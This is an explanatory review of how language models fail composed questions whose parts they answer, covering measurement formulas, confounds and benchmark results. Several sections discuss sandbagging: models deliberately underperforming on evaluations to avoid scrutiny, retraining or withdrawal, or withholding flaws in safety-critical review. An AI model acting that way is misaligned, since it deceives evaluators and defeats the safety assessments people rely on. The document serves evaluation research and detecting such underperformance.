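# Compositionality gaps in language models, and what they reveal about effort

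## What a compositionality gap is and why it bears on effort

A language model can answer two simple questions correctly and still miss a third that combines them. For example, answering "What is the capital of the country where Shakespeare's Hamlet is set?" requires knowing that Hamlet takes place in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, put this question and 19 others with the same structure to three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When Yavuz asked for each fact separately, the models got nearly all of them right. On the combined questions, their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, which would be "Denmark" for the Hamlet question.

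A few terms will recur. "In which country does Hamlet take place?" and "What is the capital of Denmark?" are *component questions*, because each asks for one step of the larger problem on its own. The question about the capital of Hamlet's country is a *composed question*: its answer requires combining the answers to the component questions. Each retrieval or inference step in the chain is a *hop*, which makes this a two-hop question. Denmark, where the first hop ends and the second begins, is the *bridge entity*. A model shows a *compositionality gap* when it fails composed questions whose component questions it answers correctly. (Researchers turn that description into a number by different formulas, so a bare percentage means little.)

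*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder and his mother is Lula. The simpler sentence "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" has the same correct ending, but it names Stevie Wonder instead of describing him.

The pattern extends beyond trivia. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write two-hop tasks as *g*(*f*(*x*)), which means applying *f* to the starting item *x* and then *g* to the result. In the Hamlet question, *x* is the play, *f* gives the country where it is set, and *g* gives that country's capital. The same notation covers arithmetic, where *f* might add 100 to 922 to get 1022 and *g* double that to get 2044. It also covers word puzzles, where *f* might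 give the opposite of "bogus", which is "authentic", and *g* translate that into Spanish.

A model can get from Hamlet to Copenhagen in two ways. It can write out the steps before it answers: Hamlet takes place in Denmark, the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, so the answer is Copenhagen. Written intermediate reasoning of this kind is called a *chain of thought*. The model can also answer straight away, in which case any combining of facts has to happen inside the network, which is called *latent composition*. Yavuz's prompts opened with three sample questions and their answers, a format that encourages an immediate reply.

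Ofir Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2022. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed compositions whose hops they could solve separately. Yang and colleagues report that the gap did not shrink in larger models, because performance improved faster on single hops than on two-hop questions.

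### From a gap to a claim about effort

A student who could name the country and name its capital, and who then wrote "Denmark" on the exam, would look careless. It is easy to read a model the same way. For the Hamlet question the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model knows that Hamlet takes place in Denmark, because it said so when asked.
2. It knows that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, because it said that too.
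3. The composed question needs those two facts and nothing else.
4. So the model could have answered it.
5. It gave a wrong answer, so it did not try.

"Did not try" is ambiguous. It can refer to how much reasoning a model writes out before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers improve performance through *inference-time scaling*, which lets a model use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before its final answer. But the model often doesn't decide how much it reasons. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed the reasoning models in their tests 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Very short reasoning under such conditions is a result of the instructions.

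"Did not try" can also mean that the model did not act so as to succeed, which is separate from how much it wrote. A model could write pages of reasoning about how to give a convincing wrong answer, while one that immediately answers "Denmark" may be giving the best answer it can produce with almost no reasoning.

Words like "try" carry assumptions from their use about people. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks researchers to avoid mentalistic language that the evidence does not warrant. It also distinguishes *capability*, whether a system can perform an act, from *propensity*, its tendency to attempt that act. The Hamlet inference conflates the two. "It could have answered" is a claim about capability, so "it did not try", in the sense of not acting so as to succeed, needs separate evidence about propensity.

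### Why evaluators want to tell "cannot" from "will not"

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability, especially in an evaluation. Cacioli contrasts a respondent who cannot answer with one who has access to the correct answer and steers away from it. The two look the same from the outside because both get the question wrong.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, gives the usual explanation for why a model might deliberately underperform. A model that recognises a test may do so if showing skill at, for instance, biosynthesis or hacking could lead to closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. Experimenters build small versions of this situation. In one that Summerfield and colleagues describe, experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and a note saying it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers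 right.

The worry also applies to work in which the model has no dangerous skill to hide. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) focuses on models that hold back on safety-critical work, such as security review, monitoring or alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended). The overseer may be a human reviewer or a weaker but more trusted model, and usually has no answer key. For example, a model might review a program and correctly explain what each of two functions does, but fail to report a flaw that arises only when they interact. That would be a compositionality gap with higher stakes than one on a trivia question, and whoever runs the software would want to know whether the model missed the flaw or kept quiet about it.

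Before suspecting a model of sandbagging, an evaluator has to rule out weak elicitation. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. When it is weak, a capable model looks incapable even if it isn't sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says elicitation should reach close to the ceiling of the system's capabilities, or evaluators should at least know how to extrapolate to that ceiling. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports an observation by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, that models which fail when simply asked, with no tools or supporting software, often succeed under better elicitation.

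So a wrong answer to a composed question has at least three possible explanations. The model may be unable to combine the facts under any conditions anyone has found. It may be able to combine them only when given room to reason or a better prompt. Or it may be able to combine them under the conditions of the test but be holding back. The EU's code of practice for AI developers addresses the last two possibilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that minimise "under-elicitation and model deception". The listed measures include adjusting the computing power a model may use during the test, adding tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and rewriting prompts.

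The difference matters most clearly in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through one type, the inability argument, in which the developer argues that a system is safe because it cannot carry out harmful cyber operations. Poor elicitation can defeat that argument, and so can sandbagging, which the template treats as a second way for the tests to mislead, though still hypothetical at the time of writing.

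A compositionality gap complicates the argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do something dangerous. Suppose a model performs every stage of an attack on request but fails whenever it is tested on the whole attack. If it cannot join the stages, the failure is somewhat reassuring, though only until a human user joins them for it. If it can join them but does not do so under test, the failure is not evidence of safety. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that underperformance in testing could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and take ordinary inability for sandbagging, which means accusing a model of strategic deception because it gave a wrong answer.

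The compositionality gap may help with detecting sandbagging. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a capability that may itself be unknown. Component questions, which test the same model on the same material, seem to provide the missing baseline, and anybody who can send the model a prompt can ask them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) calls methods for telling sandbagging from genuine incompetence essential to trustworthy evaluation. It sees value in methods that work from behaviour alone, since evaluators do not always get access to a model's *weights* (the numbers that training sets inside the network).

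### Combining is a step that can fail

The component questions test less than they seem to, because the composed question also requires the model to combine the two facts. When an evaluator asks for the capital of Denmark, the question names the country. The composed question instead refers to "the country where Shakespeare's Hamlet is set", so the model has to work out that this is Denmark and then find its capital. If it answers immediately, both steps have to happen inside the network, and the first has to produce its result in a form that the second can use.

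If one person knows plays and another, in a separate room, knows capitals, they have between them every fact the Hamlet question requires. Neither can answer it until someone carries the word "Denmark" from one room to the other, and nobody would blame that on a lack of effort. Khandelwal and Pavlick make the general point that being able to compute *f*(*x*), and to compute *g* when given its input, does not entail being able to compute *g*(*f*(*x*)).

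Evaluators also have limited evidence that the model "knows" each fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that a model that answers a sub-question correctly once may still fail to reproduce the same fact when it is embedded in a chain. The evaluator has only seen the model answer "Copenhagen" once, to one direct wording of the question.

Suppose the model could have answered. For example, it might say "Copenhagen" whenever it is allowed to write out a chain of thought, and "Denmark" only when the prompt demands an immediate reply. Then it did use too little reasoning, but because the evaluator limited it. This doesn't show whether the model was trying to succeed. To conclude that it was sandbagging, we would need a reason to think it could have reached the right answer under the actual test conditions and avoided doing so.

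A model that answers the component questions incorrectly may simply lack the facts. If it answers them correctly, missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation for its failure on the combined question, but it may still have failed to combine the facts or failed deliberately.

Summerfield and colleagues describe a relevant case from the ape-language research of the 1970s. Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was producing sentences. He then considered a more mundane explanation of the record, that Nim had learned to make rapid, random runs of signs because they brought the treat sooner. Other researchers in the field had never spelled out what such an explanation would look like.

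The ordinary explanation for a compositionality gap is that the model failed to combine two facts, and the Hamlet question gives some reason to take that explanation seriously. Yavuz's models were small, the questions were trivia, and nobody had told the models that a right answer would have bad consequences for them. It is hard to see what a model would gain by concealing the capital of Denmark. If gaps appear even under these conditions, a gap in a test of dangerous skills cannot by itself establish sandbagging. The evaluator still has to estimate how much more likely the failure is from a model that is holding back than from one that cannot combine the two facts.

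## How the gap is measured and what can inflate it

Researchers measure the compositionality gap in at least four ways, which can disagree about the same model's answers.

In an invented test of 100 items, each item consists of a composed question and its two component questions. A model answers the first component correctly on 90 items, the second on 90, and both on 82. It answers the composed question correctly on 65 items, and on 60 of those it also answers both components correctly.

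| | Composed question right | Composed question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components right | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| At least one component wrong | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Those counts give four different gaps. (Apart from the conditional failure rate, the names are just for convenience.)

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure share | items with both components right and the composed question wrong ÷ all items | 22 ÷ 100 = 22% |
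| Conditional failure rate | the same items ÷ items with both components right | 22 ÷ 82 = 26.8% |
| Accuracy difference | share with both components right − share with the composed question right | 82 − 65 = 17 points |
| Product shortfall | first component accuracy × second component accuracy − composed accuracy | 81 − 65 = 16 points |

Khandelwal and Pavlick call two of these measures the compositionality gap. Their text defines it as the joint failure share, but the line labelled as the gap in their chart of models shows the conditional failure rate. The choice matters most for models that rarely get both components right. If a model gets both components right on only 10 of 100 items and then fails all 10 composed questions, its joint failure share is 10% and its conditional failure rate is 100%.

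*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of everyday planning questions, uses the accuracy difference. In this measure, lucky successes cancel real failures. In the example, the 17 points are the 22 failures minus the 5 items that the model got right despite missing a component. If the model had got all 18 items with a missing component right by luck, the difference would shrink to 4 points, though the model would still fail 22 questions whose components it knew. The difference can even be negative. When Alazraki and colleagues compared several benchmarks, a minority of models did better on the composed questions than on both components together.

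The product shortfall comes from *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, in which Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first becomes X in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many of the world's 27 unicorns are both Scottish and female (6). The second gives the size of Peter's locker as X cubic inches and asks for the size of Timothy's, which works out at 8X (48). If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones, its expected score on the chains is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The "reasoning gap" is the actual score minus the expected score, so a shortfall is negative.

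This formula needs only three accuracies and no record of which items the model got right, but it assumes that success on one component is independent of success on the other. Suppose a model gets both components right on the same 70 items out of 100 and both wrong on the rest. The product predicts 49 correct composed questions. If the model gets exactly 49, the shortfall is zero, even though it has failed at least 21 questions whose components it answered correctly. Independence is plausible for unrelated maths problems but less so for trivia, where an obscure subject can make both facts hard to recall.

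### Correct answers without combining

On the five remaining items, the model got the composed question right but a component wrong. An example from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) shows some possible explanations. The question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States.

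A model might answer "United States" because its training text often mentions Johansson and the United States together. It might also give that answer whoever the question is about, because "United States" is a common ending for phrases about countries. A model could even get her birth year wrong and still answer correctly. If it puts her birth in 1996, the answer is the same, because the United States hosted those Games too.

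If guessing explains the five items, it has probably also helped with some of the 60 successes that look legitimate, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. The model got 5 of the 18 items with a missing component right, or 28%. Under the crude assumption that it guesses equally well whenever it fails to combine two facts it knows, about 51 or 52 of the 60 successes involved real combining and the rest were luck. The model would then have failed to combine the facts on 37% of the 82 items, not 26.8%.

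Yang and colleagues tried to remove such cases. They kept only questions whose subject and answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, a stand-in for training data they could not inspect. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with the subject removed (leaving "the year the person was born") and dropped the item if the model was still correct. They also dropped correct answers in which the model had listed several candidates or written out the bridge entity.

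They then compared this with a similar set of questions and a scoring procedure that had none of these precautions. On average, the success rate on composed questions with known components was about a third as high with the precautions as without. They also found that for 85% of the celebrity questions from Press's team, the subject and answer appear together somewhere in a single public training corpus. This makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that any model used it.

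The guessing filter introduces its own bias because it removes only correct answers. If it dropped 10 of the 60 successes in the invented example, the conditional failure rate would rise from 22 in 82 (26.8%) to 22 in 72 (30.6%), even if the model had combined the facts properly on all 10. Filtering by shared documents also left a test in which 6,975 of the 7,232 items have a year as their bridge entity, so an overall average mostly describes those items.

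Conditional failure rates are also hard to compare across models because models differ in which component questions they answer correctly. If a model answers them correctly only for famous people, its rate covers only questions about famous people, while a better-informed model's rate also covers questions about obscure ones. Yang's team therefore compares models only on items for which every model answers both component questions correctly.

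### Unstable recall

Guessing hides failures to combine. Unstable recall does the opposite and produces failures that look like them.

Suppose a model recalls any given fact 90% of the time and never makes a mistake combining the facts it recalls. It recalls both facts needed for a two-fact question 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so it fails 19% of these questions because of recall alone. With four facts, it recalls them all 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time and fails about 34% of the questions. It can fail even after answering the component questions correctly, because it has to recall the facts again for the composed question.

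In the 100-item example, accuracy on each component is also 90%. If those figures reflect this kind of unstable recall, it could account for 19 of the 26.8 percentage points in the conditional failure rate.

But 90% accuracy could just as well mean that the model always recalls nine facts in ten and never recalls the tenth. Then the component questions would reveal every missing fact, and a model that combines facts perfectly would have a conditional failure rate of zero. Asking each component question once can't distinguish these two models.

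Asking more than once can help. Take a model in between, which always recalls 80% of the facts and recalls each of the others half the time. Its accuracy is again 90%. If it combines perfectly, it still fails 10.8% of two-fact questions after one correct answer per fact. If the evaluator demands four correct answers per fact, that drops to 1.5%, because the shaky facts rarely survive. (Repetition works only because some facts are shakier than others. If every fact had the same 90% chance of recall, the survivors would be no more reliable than the rest and the 19% would remain.)

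Evaluators often run models in a mode that gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. Repeating a question word for word then gives them no new information, so they have to vary the wording.

### The double-gate protocol

*Composition Collapse* turns this idea into a procedure with two gates:

1. Ask for each fact in several wordings. An item goes forward only if the model gets every fact right in every wording.
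2. Ask each component question on its own. The model has to get all of them right.
3. Ask the composed question, and count failures only among items that passed both gates.

The resulting rate is R(d) = |E_d| ÷ |G_d|, where *d* is the number of facts in the question, G_d is the set of items that passed both gates, and E_d is the subset on which the model then got the composed question wrong. This is the conditional failure rate with a stricter requirement for including items.

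The main test has 390 composed questions about the timing of historical events. A two-fact question might ask whether the telephone or powered flight came first. Longer ones ask the model to put several events in order or to identify the events that fall within a given period. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Checking for stable recall removed 15 to 44% of the items that would have counted based on the component questions alone (14 to 48% in an appendix). Overall failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher when only the component questions were used to select items, depending on the model.

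Those two results fit together if the removed items failed more often than the others, but not overwhelmingly more often. For instance, if the stability check removes 30% of items and the failure rate falls by 6 percentage points, the removed items must have failed 20 points more often than the ones that stayed. So unstable recall inflates the gap, but on this test it accounts for a modest part of it. Every model with enough items to measure still failed more than half of the composed questions by the time they involved four or five facts.

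The stricter gate also leaves less data. The base models, which had not been trained for chat, recalled so few facts consistently that fewer than five items passed at any question length. Even for the better models, some results on eight-fact questions rest on only 11 or 15 items, with an uncertainty of more than 25 points in either direction, according to the paper.

One check in the paper tries to eliminate recall by giving one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, invented facts in the prompt and asking it to combine them. The researchers report that it failed 32 of the 36 composed questions whose component questions it had answered correctly (88.9%), but the failures they list by task add up to 28 (77.8%). A bigger problem is that, for one of the spatial tasks, the same table lists 97% accuracy on 33 composed questions, or roughly one error, but also 11 failures among the 12 questions whose components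 the model had answered correctly. Both can't be true under a single scoring rule, so this check adds little until somebody corrects the figures.

### Scoring errors and prompt format

A model can also combine the facts correctly and still be marked wrong. *Composition Collapse* examines 251 failures that had passed both gates and attributes 70 of them (27.9%) to scoring or format problems, such as a badly formed answer after substantially correct reasoning. Yet the paper also says that such problems account for roughly 14 to 21% of gate-passing errors.

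These figures are inconsistent. The 251 cases are all gate-passing errors, so by the published counts the share should be 28% (70 of 251), and the paper doesn't explain how it got the lower range. Dividing by all of the roughly 1,800 gate-passing items doesn't give that range either, because the result is only 4%. The 28% comes from two smaller side tests, though, so the share in the 390-question test could be different.

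The other 181 failures count as failures of composition, but in 27 of them the model replied that it had insufficient evidence. Declining to answer is different from combining two dates wrongly, especially for an evaluator who cares about effort. Without those 27, the share of clear composition failures falls from 72% to 61%.

The grader was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the researchers re-marked 225 of its decisions by hand and found that it had accepted only 57% of the answers the researcher considered correct, and only 24% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so the grader was probably more accurate on ordinary ones. Still, rejecting correct answers makes models look worse at combining facts than they are. It also wrongly excludes items at the gates when the rejected answer is a component answer.

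Even the instructions about how to reply change the result. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 composed questions in three formats, all with facts that it had already shown it knew:

| Reply format | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning, then a tagged answer | 26.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% |
| Tagged answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% | 54.9% |
| Plain text | 15.6% | 45.9% | 38.5% |

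The model gave the same final answer in all three formats on only 24 of the 122 questions. The failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, rises from 74% to 84% down the table, even though wrong answers become much rarer. The plain-text row is less reliable because the researchers had to extract answers from the last line of each reply. The gap isn't a fixed property of the model, since it changes by 10 points when only the reply instructions change.

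### Component questions can give away the plan

Evaluators usually write the component questions themselves, so they have already done some of the work by deciding which steps the problem needs and in what order.

In an example from Alazraki and colleagues, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. The composed question is how many items go into the cabinet, and the answer is 5. One component question is which items go in. The other is how many go in, but its wording already lists the drill, the extension cords and the leaf blower as the items to store, so the model only has to add 1, 3 and 1.

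This is a sensible way to test addition separately from common sense. But answering both component questions correctly doesn't show that a model would notice, without being told, that it needs to sort the tools before counting them. If it then fails the composed question, it may be unable to plan the steps rather than unable to combine two results.

The Hamlet question needs so little planning that this hardly matters. It matters more when a model reviewing a program misses a flaw in how two functions interact. Suppose the evaluator then asks what the first function returns when it finds no matches, and what the second does with an empty list. Two correct answers would show that the model understands the code, but by asking those questions the evaluator has shown it where to look, and finding the place to look may have been the hard part.

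One remedy is to put the plan into the composed question too. Hosseini and colleagues do this with their chained maths problems, where the prompt tells the model to solve the first problem, call the answer X and use X in the second. A model that falls short on these problems was given the plan and failed to carry it out.

Composed questions are also longer, and extra text can distract a model. Hosseini's team found that some models could solve the first problem alone but failed it when the second was also in the prompt, even though the first didn't depend on the second. To test whether length was the whole explanation, the researchers gave four models a second problem alongside an unrelated first one. Accuracy on the second problem barely fell. The models did noticeably worse when the second problem depended on the first one's answer, even counting only the cases where they had solved the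 first. Distraction therefore explains some of the shortfall, but models also have difficulty using an earlier result.

### Supplying the steps instead of asking about them

All the measures so far rely on a model's answers to component questions asked separately. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, argue that such measures can only show which successes and failures occur together. A model's answer to an isolated question may not reflect what it relies on when it does the whole task, and a failed step may have had no effect on the final answer.

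Their alternative is an experiment. They break each task into steps, draw up a map of which steps depend on which, and control the *prerequisites*, the earlier steps that a later one needs. They run the later step under three conditions, which for the Hamlet question would look like this:

- **Absent.** The evaluator asks only for the capital of the country where Hamlet is set. Accuracy in this condition is the *natural capability*.
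- **Supplied.** The prompt also contains the question about where Hamlet is set, with the answer "Denmark". Accuracy here is the *intrinsic capability*.
- **Corrupted.** The prompt contains the same question with a wrong answer, such as "Norway". Accuracy here is the *resilience capability*.

If accuracy rises a lot when the model gets the correct prerequisites, errors in the earlier steps were causing many of its failures. If accuracy stays low, the model has trouble with the later step itself.

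Two further scores measure how much a single prerequisite matters. In their simplest form they are:

- **Necessity score** = (accuracy with all prerequisites supplied − accuracy with this one withheld) ÷ accuracy with all supplied
- **Sufficiency score** = (accuracy with only this one supplied − accuracy with none) ÷ (1 − accuracy with none)

Negative values count as zero. In one of their tasks, supplying a single prerequisite raised accuracy from 27% to 65%. Its sufficiency score is 0.38 ÷ 0.73, or 52%, so supplying this one answer fixed about half of the failures. The researchers also compute both scores with prerequisites corrupted instead of missing.

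Hu and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks involving images and video. On steps they class as cognitive, average accuracy was 41% without help and 72% when the models were given correct prerequisites, which removed over half of the errors. On spatial steps, it rose only from 56% to 67%. Much of the trouble therefore lay in the steps before reasoning, even though the unaided scores made reasoning look like the models' weakest area. Supplying the single most useful prerequisite gave 84% of the benefit of supplying them all. That prerequisite was rarely the one on which the model scored worst, so a model's weakest component isn't necessarily the reason it fails the whole task.

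Corrupted prerequisites lowered accuracy on perception and spatial steps for all 12 models. On cognitive steps, however, 10 of the 12 did better with wrong answers in the prompt than with no prerequisites at all. A randomly chosen wrong answer contains little useful information about the task, but the question that comes with it shows the model which step to consider. As in the garage problem, the decomposition itself seems to help the model. Some models may also have recognised the answers as wrong and worked out the right ones.

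The experiment can't settle which, because no condition supplies the questions without any answers. The correct and corrupted conditions also differ in format. For steps about locations, the researchers drew the right answer onto the image but gave wrong answers only as text. The method also assumes that a model with "Denmark" in its prompt is in the same position as one that worked out "Denmark" itself. When a model answers immediately, this assumption leaves untested whether the model can use the result of the first hop in the second, which is the step in doubt.

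## How large the gap is on ordinary tasks

Models show compositionality gaps on household chores, trivia and school arithmetic, where they have no evident reason to hold back. To judge whether a gap is suspicious, an evaluator needs to compare it with the *baseline gap*, which is the gap that comparable models show when they have no known training or incentive to underperform. Published figures range from about zero to more than 70%. Papers use different formulas to calculate the gap, but this explains only part of the range.

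### Common sense plus one sum

AgentCoMa, the benchmark that contains the garage problem, has 180 composed questions in its test set. They are spread evenly over five settings: housework, online shopping, science experiments, a smart assistant and travel planning. Each requires a common-sense choice among several things and then one arithmetic operation. For example, one question describes a tiled kitchen of 3.5 by 4 metres and a carpeted bedroom of 4.5 by 5 metres, and asks how many square metres of floor to mop. The solver has to realise that nobody mops carpet and then multiply 3.5 by 4. People wrote all the questions, because GPT-4o kept giving away the common-sense part when the researchers asked it for similar ones. (It wrote an ironing problem that explains that wool sweaters shouldn't be ironed.)

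Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open-weight models (whose weights anybody can download) with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters. Every prompt contained two worked examples and told the model to answer step by step, so all the results use a chain of thought. The median accuracy was above 85% on each type of component question, nearly 75% for answering both correctly, and 42% on the composed questions.

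The table shows seven of the 61 models, including those with the largest and smallest gaps. The gap here is how often a model gets both components right minus how often it gets the composed question right.

| | Common-sense question | Arithmetic question | Both | Composed question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 89.4% | 86.1% | 77.2% | 36.1% | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% | 35.0 |
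| Qwen3 32B | 95.6% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% | 35.0 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning 14.7B | 95.6% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 62.2% | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 96.1% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 16.6 |
| EXAONE Deep 2.4B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 36.1% | 23.3% | 12.8 |
| People without special expertise | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% | −3.9 |

With 180 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. EXAONE Deep 2.4B has the smallest gap mainly because it rarely gets both components right.

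Llama 3.3 70B had the best score on the composed questions but still made some odd mistakes. In one practice question, it plays a virtual fitness coach that awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. The user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two soccer matches and four basketball games, and run the London Marathon once. When the researchers asked only which events qualified, the model counted ten players in a basketball match and left basketball out. When they asked for the number of medals, it again counted two teams of five, but then added "multiple matches per session" and awarded four medals for basketball. Its total was 7 instead of 3. Nothing in the prompt rewarded a wrong medal count, though an evaluator looking for sandbagging might take the invented session for a pretext.

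The last row of the table comes from 45 people with at least a high-school education, who worked without calculators, search engines or AI. Each answered 12 questions, for a total of 540 answers to 540 questions, and nobody saw both a composed question and its components. The 78.9% therefore combines answers from different people, so the study can't show how often someone who can answer both components gets the composed question wrong. It does show that people find the composed questions about as easy as the components. All 61 models scored below 82.8% on the composed questions, although many beat people on both types of component question.

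### Does mixing types of reasoning explain the gap?

Alazraki and colleagues gave 16 of the models two older tests in which both steps are the same kind. MultiArith has 180 school problems with two arithmetic steps, such as working out how many customers a waiter has after some leave and others arrive. Bamboogle has 125 two-hop trivia questions. The prompts again had two worked examples and asked for a chain of thought.

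| Average of 16 models | Both components | Composed question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 98% | 97% | 1 |
| Bamboogle | 53% | 52% | 1 |
| AgentCoMa | 80% | 51% | 29 |

The models may have failed to combine facts they knew more often than the small gap on Bamboogle suggests, because lucky successes can cancel out those failures. The researchers report that the model had also missed a component in over 80% of Bamboogle failures, so it knew both components in less than 20%. Since the models failed 48% of the questions, that could be nearly 10% of all questions, or about 18% of those with both components right.

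Even so, the contrast with AgentCoMa is large, and the researchers attribute it to the mixture of common sense and arithmetic. That may be right, but the tests differ in other ways. MultiArith dates from 2015, so its questions have had a decade to enter training data. AgentCoMa's questions also include prices and quantities for things the solver should ignore. A cleaner comparison would keep the question style the same and change only whether the two steps are of the same kind.

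To test whether the extra numbers were distracting the models, the researchers added them to the common-sense questions, which don't need them. Average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, much less than the drop on composed questions. Small models lost the most accuracy, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 81% to 63%. A prompt that makes the model write out follow-up questions and answer them one by one reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points. The researchers also wrote 30 questions with the arithmetic first and the common sense second. Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of the arithmetic parts, 70% of the common-sense parts and 37% of the composed questions right, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on the order, though this was a small test of one model.

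They also looked for a cause in the training data and inside the models. Because most training data isn't public, they used Min-K%++, a score that is lower when a model assigns unusually low probability to the least predictable parts of a text. The composed questions scored lower than either type of component question, which suggests that they were rarer in training. But this compares only types of question, so it doesn't show whether the models failed more often on the composed questions with the lowest scores.

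The researchers measured the share of Llama 3.1 8B's attention that goes to the prompt while the model writes its answer. It was 70.8% for composed questions, 71.5% for common-sense questions and 72.2% for arithmetic. These differences are statistically significant, but a shift of about one point is a weak explanation for a 35-point gap.

For two models, the researchers identified the neurons that contribute most to the correct answer on each type of question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for composed questions overlapped 39% with those for arithmetic but only 3% with those for common sense. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the overlaps were 54% and 10%. The researchers conclude that on composed questions, the models fall back on their arithmetic neurons and leave the common-sense ones largely inactive.

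The overlap could also come from the similarity of the questions and their answers. In the garage problem, the composed question and the arithmetic question have almost the same wording and the same answer, 5. The common-sense question contains none of the quantities, and its answer is a list of tools. Two nearly identical questions with the same answer would probably share neurons whatever kind of reasoning they required, so the overlap would probably look much the same even if the researchers' account were wrong.

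### Bigger models and smaller gaps

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the conditional failure rate on four tasks, with 100 examples of each:

- give the opposite of a word in Spanish
- add 100 to a number and double the result
- name the capital of the country a park is in
- give the birth year of a book's author

The prompts contained ten input-output pairs and no explanation, so a model had to work out the rule from pairs such as 922 and 2044.

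In the Llama 3 family, the failure rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. These declines differ from what Press's team found in GPT-3 models, but they level off, since the 405-billion Llama did no better than the 70-billion one. The task matters more than the model's size. In an extended test of 18 tasks, Llama 3 3B's failure rate ranged from 20% to 100%.

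On AgentCoMa, how much model size matters depends partly on the formula. The average accuracy difference is 33 points for the six models with up to 8 billion parameters and 26 points for the ten larger ones, a modest improvement. The conditional failure rate improves more. It can be roughly estimated because Alazraki and colleagues report how many of the failed composed questions had both components right: 58% for the smaller models and 83% for the larger ones. The larger models failed 38% of the composed questions, and 83% of that is about 32% of all items. They got both components right on 88% of items, so their conditional failure rate is about 36% (32 ÷ 88). The same calculation gives about 59% for the smaller models.

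The gap also shrank with size on the chained school maths problems. Hosseini and colleagues tested 2024 models on 1,200 such chains, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table shows how far each model's accuracy on the chains fell below the product of its accuracies on the two separate problems.

| Larger or costlier model | Shortfall (points) | Smaller or cheaper model | Shortfall (points) |
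|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.9 | Llama 3 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18.0 | Gemma 2 9B | 37.3 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both solved more than 90% of the ordinary problems, so the shortfall was hard to predict from their scores on single problems. Specialised maths training didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of a set of difficult competition problems but fewer than 60% of the chained school problems.

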